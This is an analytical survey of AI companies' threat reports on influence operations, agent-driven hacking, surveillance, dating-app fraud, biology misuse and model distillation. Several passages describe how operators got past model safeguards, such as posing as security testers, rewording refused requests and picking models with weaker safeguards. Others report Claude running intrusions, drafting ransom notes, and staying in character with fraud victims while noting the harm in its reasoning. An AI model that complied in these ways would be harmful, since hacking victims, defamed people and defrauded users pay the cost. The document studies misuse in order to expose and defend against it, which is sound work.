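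Indicators go out of date quickly. An operator can register another domain, and GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic therefore also built detection around the GTG-54002 operation's behaviour, which is harder to change than a domain.

Who receives information privately depends on the case. Anthropic gave indicators from the Bangladeshi operation to the platforms that carried its videos, and sent those from the Russian and Iranian cases to industry and research partners. After the data thefts by suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group, it contacted government authorities, other companies and the victims. Anthropic usually doesn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell what each one did with the information.

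Other AI developers are important recipients because an operation may use several companies' models, in which case each developer sees only part of the work. The people behind "Stop News" also made videos with other companies' tools, but OpenAI couldn't confirm which ones. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude, which couldn't make images, write image prompts, and probably used them with another company's model.

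Journalists in the target country may not learn the full extent of an operation until the public report comes out. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, told Global Voices that his team hadn't recognised the full extent of the DRC operation before Anthropic described it. He also warned that officials can use accusations of disinformation against real journalists, and cited Stanis Bujakera, whom the Congolese authorities arrested in 2023 for allegedly spreading false information. A company should consider that danger before it gives a government a list of suspected fake news sites, because a real newsroom listed by mistake could face the same accusations.

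### The reports since 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported on state-backed users in February 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, which covered five campaigns it had disrupted in three months, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. One came from Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, which Meta also took action against. A year after the joint disclosure, OpenAI described itself as the first AI research lab to publish reports on such disruptions.

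OpenAI published a report combining hacking and influence cases in October 2024, and further collections in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026. The June 2025 edition had ten cases, including employment fraud. In June 2026 OpenAI tried a narrower format with *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which covered Chinese-origin campaigns on one theme, including a cluster it named "Tech and Tariffs". It has also republished cases from its October 2025 report as separate web pages. OpenAI seems to be moving towards shorter, more focused reports, but the change may not be permanent.

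Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, covered a commercial influence network, stolen security-camera passwords, recruitment fraud and malware written by someone with limited technical skills. According to Abidi's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited*, Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone had successfully deployed the password, recruitment or malware schemes. Another report followed in August, and one in November described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. The September 2026 report again covered many cases, including nine influence operations.

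A report that collects several cases makes them easier to compare, but readers may wait months for it. Anthropic's September 2026 report included operations that the company had disrupted as early as December 2025. A report on one case or theme can come out sooner and cover the evidence in more detail, but it shows less about how common the abuse is.

The reports also differ in content. OpenAI's influence cases tend to follow its scheme of actor, behaviour and completions, while Anthropic's usually include how the company found the account and a list of indicators. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI has used since its first influence report in May 2024. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* is closer to a general security bulletin, because Mandiant's work inside hacked companies lets Google describe parts of an attack that didn't involve its own model.

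## What have the reports found about influence operations?

Most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed reached few real people. The ones that did better got their material into newspapers, websites or radio programmes that already had an audience. In the most successful one OpenAI has reported, Russian operators tricked schools in Peru into holding events that ended up in the news, and a member of the European Parliament responded. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors.

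### How the Breakout Scale works

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale while he worked at Graphika. He explained in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) that outside researchers seldom know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can't easily tell whether it succeeded. But they can see where its content goes from the moment somebody posts it. He therefore based the scale on the number of platforms and communities (groups of connected users, such as a party's supporters) the content reaches, and on signs that news media or public figures have picked it up.

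| Category | How far the content travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of political posts in Kenya |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | An Iranian operation's comments on the US-Iran war |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fake influencers who attacked the Muslim Brotherhood |
| 4 | News media outside the social networks | Articles by invented journalists |
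| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | The Russian operation in Peru |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of the cases below |

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. One article in a small newspaper can put an operation in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it, while a fake post with a million views may stay in Category Two because it never leaves its platform.

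The scale also doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that an operation has influence only if people behave differently than they would have without it. To measure that, researchers might compare towns that could receive a propaganda broadcast with similar towns that couldn't. Neither company has published anything like this for its cases, so their grades are evidence of exposure but not of persuasion.

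### Dark Clark: fake emails, real news

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. OpenAI called the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a think tank. Much of the Russian operation's work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine. The events had to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire but many Poles revile because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* says that the Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event, a Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament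 suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The evidence is better for the later steps than for the earlier ones. Lautman notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI confirmed the articles had appeared. But the claim that several schools complied and sent back photographs comes from the operators' own reports.

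OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the first operation it had placed at that level, because it had evidence of public comments by politicians in several countries, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. If a government had imposed an entry ban because of the story, the operation would have qualified for Category Six. But the Polish politician might well have said much the same without the Peru story, since Bandera was already a sensitive subject in Poland.

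Mia Clark's think tank, the Social Research Center, took much more work. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators hired and directed local researchers, who apparently did not know their employers were in Russia. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote original articles. OpenAI found more than 60 articles on the centre's site and called it the most complex front it had disrupted. The operators may have wanted the research to earn the centre a good reputation that they could use later.

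24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, which relays an NBC News story, says OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre because they had used ChatGPT to write reports about its salaries, hiring and dismissals. The same article describes fake recordings from Ecuador and Bolivia. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government's denial shows that officials noticed the rumour, but it doesn't show how many people believed it.

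OpenAI didn't name a Russian agency as the sponsor. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian body. That would make sense if they worked for Politology, but a contractor hoping for its business might ask the same questions.

### Bogus Bylines: seven journalists who didn't exist

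The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", sent articles to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* explains that the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it edit them to suit a particular publication's requirements, and then asked it for an email to the editor. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the US-Iran war began.

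The disguises weren't especially good. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, called himself an American freelance writer, but an editor could have quickly checked his Instagram and X accounts. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), Instagram's account information placed him in Iran, and X showed that he connected through a West Asian version of its app.

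The figure of almost 100 articles includes syndicated copies and some posts that no editor had approved. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and later took down their author pages. At Daily Kos, a progressive American site, one of the fake authors posted in the community section, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before they appear. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm.

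The operators also posted batches of comments on social media in English and Persian. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reported that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The comparison is useful because the same people wrote both about the same war. It fits OpenAI's wider finding from the two operations that campaigns to place stories in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts.

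The finding is plausible, but the grades alone can't prove it, because the scale always ranks anything in the news media above anything that stays on social networks. Many of the articles also drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI would need the outlets' readership figures to compare the audiences properly.

### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and the material that state media distributed reached the widest audience.

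| Case | What the operation produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Pro-Russian radio scripts, articles and posts | 4 |
| GTG-34001, Iran | Campaign plans and messages for state propaganda bodies | 3 |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | Invented news for rural viewers | 3 |
| GTG-84002, United Arab Emirates | Fake influencers, a front charity and ghost-written UN testimony | 3 |
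| GTG-54002, six continents | Fake news websites | 2 |
| GTG-84005, Malaysia | Fake accounts and false dossiers on opponents | 2 |
| GTG-84006, Iranian opposition | Impersonation of an activist, and videos with AI-generated speakers | 2 |
| GTG-54004, Kenya | Posts that praised a minister and attacked the opposition | 1 |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not graded |

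A difference of one category in these ratings means little. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a three although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, and rated the Malaysian operation a two with much the same result. The Iranian opposition network also got a two, even though its outlets included satellite television and shortwave radio, because Anthropic saw its content distributed only through the network's own media.

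State media items don't always reach a large audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles in Russian about Moldovan politics. The one Telegram post that Anthropic could match exactly to Claude's text had about 2,000 views. In another of the four Russian accounts, an employee of a state broadcaster had Claude write screen captions and voice-over scripts, and at least one piece went on air.

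### The radio station in Bangui

Anthropic gave its highest grade to GTG-04001. The account belonged to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, whom Anthropic identified as Politology's local media coordinator. The coordinator produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to All Eyes on Wagner, Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

The coordinator chose the topics and talking points, which typically praised Russia and attacked France, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. The coordinator also told Claude to avoid formatting habits that would reveal the text was written by AI. The result looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Some of it reached the national broadcaster through a deal that exchanged airtime for places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

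Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The coordinator had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scores depended partly on politics, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

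Other requests were more directly political. The operation kept regularly updated files on opposition politicians. It prepared statements for the president's spokesperson and for the director of the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui. It also forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, using original design files.

The coordinator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator then switched to a version that cited anonymous sources. The refusal may still have mattered a great deal to the people concerned, because a false accusation like this could get someone arrested or killed. In Malaysia, Claude also objected to a dossier it had identified as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording to keep the project going. In both cases, the model resisted the most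 explicit request better than a reworded one.

Anthropic chose Category Four because the material was broadcast daily on FM radio, spread through Telegram channels and appeared in local news outlets. AI made the station's airtime cheaper to fill, but the station had been on the air for years before chatbots could write scripts, and Wagner had already paid for its transmitter and for building its audience.

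### The Burke Institute and Fish Food

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a front organisation, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the users had hidden their location to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the campaign reached relatively small audiences.

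The institute's website contained old research, some of it credited to the wrong people. One article about a Chinese-Pakistani infrastructure project seems to have come from Cambridge University Press, but the site credited it to a Nottingham professor who specialises in South Asian politics. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes how ChatGPT was used to write the social media posts that sent people to the site and made the institute look active. OpenAI's models hadn't written any of the site's content. Dark Clark's think tank was much more convincing because it paid people to do real research.

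The "Fish Food" operation, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, had links to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) explains that the number of views its posts received depended on the size of the account that posted them. This is some of the clearest evidence about what limits these operations, because it suggests that well-written text is not enough to attract readers.

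From the start, most influence operations received low grades. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first influence report, in May 2024, scored above two, according to The Record. STORM-2035, the Iranian operation that OpenAI banned that August, also scored two. By February 2026 another operation, "Trolling Stone", had reached the low end of Category Four. These cases are too few to show a trend, especially since a single news report can raise a grade by two categories.

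### Does AI add efficiency or persuasion?

The operators mostly used AI for office work, such as drafting and translating posts, editing articles, writing software to manage fake accounts and, as in Bangui, helping to supervise employees. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign about American data centres, also had ChatGPT polish their work reports. In Kenya, one person supplied hashtags and an argument and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts. The same person advertised shops the same way.

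OpenAI's investigators have long argued that AI makes influence operations more efficient but not fundamentally different. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). In October 2025 his colleague Michael Flossman described "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", as WSFL's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported. A year later OpenAI wrote that even Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines resembled sophisticated operations from before AI.

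The evidence on reach mostly supports them. The French agency's fake news sites published in about 20 languages but attracted little observable interest. Dark Clark had the most success with a trick that needed only a plausible email to a school.

A Chinese official asked ChatGPT for a plan to smear Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, partly by stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that hashtags attacking her and complaining about the tariffs appeared on a forum for Japanese graphic artists in late October 2025, as she took office. If the same group was responsible, it acted without ChatGPT's plan. The group had produced much of its content with other tools.

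Bogus Bylines is harder to reconcile with the efficiency argument. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled with this a few years ago. An organisation that could have hired a good translator only saves money by using AI, but one that couldn't may get articles published that editors would otherwise have rejected, so AI can help with distribution too.

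The hardest case for the argument received a low grade. In GTG-84006, people whom Anthropic linked to the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. An AI agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, didn't realise they were talking to an AI. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. A human impostor could have done this with one or two contacts, but would have found it exhausting with dozens.

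Such an operation doesn't need a large audience, so the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. The UN testimony in the Emirati case didn't need wide exposure either, because its intended audience was a single council in Geneva. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony had influenced anyone there.

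The claim that AI only makes influence operations more efficient is fairly well supported for mass propaganda, where distribution is the bottleneck. It is much weaker for private conversations, because the companies can count messages and contacts but have no measure of whether the other person was persuaded.

### Why operators exaggerate their success

Dark Clark's operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could read what they told their superiors. The operators claimed credit for events they hadn't caused and asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' results.

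This is likely because the operators' pay, budget or next contract depends on looking effective. A manager in Moscow can't easily tell whether a protest in La Paz grew because of a fake recording or because people were already angry, and the operators know this. The manager may not want to look too closely, since he probably has to report a success to his own boss. Commercial firms have the same incentive to look effective to their clients.

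Operators can also fake some measures of success. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for a senior official's account, and its users could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. A client who saw the total on the dashboard might mistake artificial views for public interest.

Investigators therefore have to treat these reports as leads and look for evidence elsewhere. The Chinese official, for example, described an effort to fake a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. OpenAI's investigators found that false rumours of the dissident's death had circulated online in 2023, and Voice of America's Chinese service had written about them at the time.

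## What have the reports found about hacking, surveillance, fraud and model copying?

Investigators can tell whether a hacking operation worked more easily than whether propaganda did, because they can count the break-ins and the stolen records. The cases published since August 2025 show AI agents (models that run commands and use the results to choose their next step) carrying out more of each attack. People still choose most of the targets, and the methods are mostly old.

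### From help with code to carrying out attacks

The hackers described in Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, mostly wanted programming help. By that summer, a criminal was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this criminal GTG-2002 and estimates that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services.

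The criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester and gave Claude standing instructions on how to work. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped to get into them and chose which data to take. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes for amounts between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic reported the demands but not whether anyone paid.

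The next major case was espionage. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the company labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence". The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*.

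That percentage is hard to interpret because hacking has no natural unit of work. Choosing which ministry to attack is one step, but it may matter more than the many steps needed to scan 1,000 computers. Some security researchers have also criticised the report the percentage comes from. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen criminals and political activists work in much the same way as GTG-1002. In those cases people still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

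A person made each targeting decision for GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group that used hotel Wi-Fi. Claude then ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and one of its email campaigns took messages from at least eight of them. The group also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and the software for a drone's vision system.

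The suspected ShinyHunters criminals, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, gave their agents more freedom. They set a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let the agent explore systems that they often didn't understand themselves. One of the criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person then collected login tokens, which can open an account without a password, for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

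The criminals also stole API keys for AI models from their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with computing power supplied by the key's owner.

A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report, so more AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. An agent mainly reduces the effort an attack takes, which lets criminals target small organisations that previously wouldn't have been worth it.

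### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic picks its case studies because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not the total number of such bans. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. This produced 13,873 recorded actions.

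Most of the hackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. The most common use was developing malware, found in 560 accounts (67.3%). Moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network was much rarer, found in 54 accounts (6.5%).

The first figure, 67.3%, is the share of accounts in the sample whose users worked on malware. Anthropic had already banned every account in the sample for malicious cyber activity, as *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) makes clear. The sample doesn't cover the millions of accounts that Anthropic banned for other reasons, so some press reports were wrong to claim that two-thirds of all banned accounts belonged to attackers.

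Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. If they had multiplied these instead, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could have scored zero. The score is a guide to which cases deserve attention and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

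The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods, so the rise wasn't simply due to hackers asking for help with more kinds of task. Requests to develop malware became less common, while requests to look up accounts on a compromised system and send data out automatically became more common.

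Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The choice of accounts could also matter, because if investigators became better at documenting what happened inside victims' networks, more of the serious cases would have had enough detail to enter the sample. The case studies also show more work inside networks, so a rise is believable, but its size is much less certain.

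The 54 accounts that moved around inside networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that difference probably comes from how the score is calculated, since anyone inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact.

GTG-1002, a state espionage group, scored 100 for risk but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude link the steps of an attack without waiting for a person. A detection system that only counts suspicious techniques could therefore rank a beginner above this group.

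### Do the companies disagree about what is new?

In October 2025 OpenAI reported "no evidence of new tactics" in the hacking cases it had disrupted, and no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. One Russian-speaking developer used several accounts to work on password-stealing malware, but OpenAI's models didn't run any of it.

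By contrast, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals.

Google changed its assessment during 2026. In September it had "not yet observed" hackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It had already investigated an attacker who used agents to plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

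Google's next *AI Threat Tracker*, on 16 November, reported that hackers had found and exploited software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the evidence came from an exposed server. The server held stolen data and a system that used several AI models to turn newly published security fixes into attacks and launch them. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

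Google still described the methods as familiar. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Anthropic likewise found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique.

The companies largely agree about methods, and much of their apparent disagreement is about what counts as "new". OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers anything they couldn't have found in public sources. Anthropic looks at uplift, or how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Suppose someone uses AI to carry out an attack in a weekend that would otherwise have taken a year of study. If all the information was public, there would be nothing new by OpenAI's test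 but a lot of uplift by Anthropic's.

OpenAI's model supplied code to the Russian-speaking developer, while in many of Anthropic's cases Claude ran commands on victims' computers. Both accounts can be true because they concern different users, products and periods. OpenAI's finding was more than a year old by November 2026, so it is weak evidence about what newer agents can do.

Google's "first time" can only mean the first time Google saw it, because Anthropic had already described a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose agents looked for weaknesses in live systems and exploited them without supervision. A person had chosen the target, though, so whether that counts as fully autonomous depends on whether you consider choosing the target part of the attack.

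Some of Anthropic's cases involved previously unreported flaws. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to find several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about novelty, because a new flaw is different from a new kind of attack. But unreported flaws are still dangerous to victims, because the manufacturer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

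Google thinks that current AI attack agents trade stealth for speed, which leaves more traces for defenders to find. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI security-testing tool, against real organisations since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's warning that the tool lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

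### Surveillance, fraud and biology

A Claude subscriber helped build Lakana 360, a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. Anthropic tracks the subscriber as GTG-50027 and thinks the person was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The system can produce a file on any phone number without a court order, although Malian law requires one for some of the records.

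Claude did most of the project's engineering, according to Anthropic, but it didn't analyse the people under surveillance. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many engineers the consultant would have needed without Claude, so its account describes the uplift without measuring it. The ban ended Claude's help with the software but didn't shut the system down, because it runs on local computers with another model.

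In the fraud case, GTG-15001, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. These conversations contained about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, who handled things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Users had to buy more credit to keep chatting.

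Anthropic found no new method of misuse here, so Claude helped the fraud almost entirely by increasing its scale. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, which made the fraud hard to recognise from a single conversation. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users said they were seriously ill, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

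AI also helps people avoid fraud. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. But the estimate compares how often people used it for each purpose, not how much money was lost or saved, and a single operation like the dating network can reach thousands of people.

The biological cases are the hardest to judge, because the same research can help prevent a disease or make it more dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher had spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution but had hidden their location to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the account but didn't claim that the researcher meant harm.

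Anthropic judged the uplift to be "limited" and mostly "clerical", covering data analysis, ideas for studies and their design. "Clerical" is an odd description of study design, but the models used were older or smaller ones that Anthropic considers incapable of expert biology. Its classifiers had blocked this kind of work on stronger models. Anthropic couldn't compare the research with and without Claude, so its estimate depends heavily on its own view of what its models can do.

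The classifiers don't always keep such work off the stronger models. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic doesn't take its biological cases as a sign that an attack is imminent. It searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

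### Who is copying the models?

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is legitimate when a laboratory uses its own models or has permission. Anthropic calls it illicit when a laboratory does it secretly, on a large scale and without authorisation. The most useful answers for training include the model's reasoning, because the new model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

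Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so laboratories there usually get access through resellers with large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The table gives the traffic Anthropic attributed to five of these laboratories in 2026. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals, on the assumption that the first two periods cover all of May, June and July.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
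|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign averaged about half as much daily traffic as Alibaba's, though its total was much smaller. The Alibaba-linked operators peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, far more than a person would normally type, though a business that had built Claude into its software could easily send as many.

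According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to train several versions of its Qwen models. Some of the other traffic served different purposes. Zhipu, for example, used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The totals therefore measure how heavily the laboratories used Claude, but not how much their own models improved as a result.

Anthropic isn't the only company affected. By its account, OpenAI has been drawing attention to distillation attacks since early 2025.

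### Is copying a safety problem or a commercial one?

Distillation clearly hurts the company whose model is copied, because it helps competitors undercut it. Google described this commercial harm in its report on the last quarter of 2025. It had blocked more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, mostly to protect its intellectual property, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers, and had not seen advanced state-backed hacking groups attack leading models directly.

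Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem because a model trained on Claude's answers gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Claude's classifiers, for instance, run on Anthropic's computers, so the copy doesn't include them. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a distilled model could help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on had little to do with either subject. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any technical task.

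But Anthropic's threat report gives no figures for this research, and the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The other laboratories can add their own safeguards, and they might eventually have reached similar abilities without Claude. A useful test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on Claude's answers and one not, and measure what dangerous help each can give and how often each refuses to give it.

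Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The material the two companies forwarded included working passwords and internal company documents. Forwarding it is a serious breach of customers' privacy, whether or not it makes any model more dangerous.

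For most of these campaigns, the commercial harm is better documented than the safety harm. The Zhipu case supports Anthropic's safety argument more strongly because Zhipu specifically tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing a new model. It started with Fable but abandoned it after the safeguards interfered. It then switched to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose those two models because they thought the models had weaker safeguards.

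## How far can the companies' reports be trusted?

An AI company that publishes a threat report usually holds the only copy of the conversations it describes. It also chooses which cases to publish, and its own product caused some of the harm. This limits what readers can conclude from the reports, though it doesn't make them false.

### What the chosen cases can't show

Anthropic's September 2026 report infers trends, such as the growing autonomy of AI in hacking, from cases that the company admits aren't typical. A report compiled this way might not mention a more ordinary kind of abuse, such as asking a chatbot for a scam email, even if it had become ten times as common.

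To show a trend in abuse, Anthropic would have to report how many cases of each kind it found in each period and how its traffic and detection methods had changed. Its ban totals don't help much because they aren't broken down by reason.

The published cases also depend on where investigators look, so a country that nobody is watching could have plenty of abuse and no published cases. If Anthropic's wording is precise, its detection systems found only two of the nine influence operations it reported (the Malaysian platform and the Russian state-media accounts). Its investigators found five on their own. The other two started with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders in Kenya on its own service.

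Companies have good reason to publish unusual cases, because defenders learn more from a new method than from another example of an old one. The reports are therefore much better evidence that a type of abuse can happen than of how often it does.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the espionage group it linked to the Chinese state, drew the sharpest criticism. Some researchers called it "made up" and others thought it overstated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Critics who were more specific mostly complained that they couldn't check the report's claims.

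Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic's report on an AI cyberattack contained no indicators of compromise. He added that security products could already detect the hackers' off-the-shelf techniques, so defenders could do nothing with the report. A consultant who goes by Kostas T also complained about the missing indicators and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

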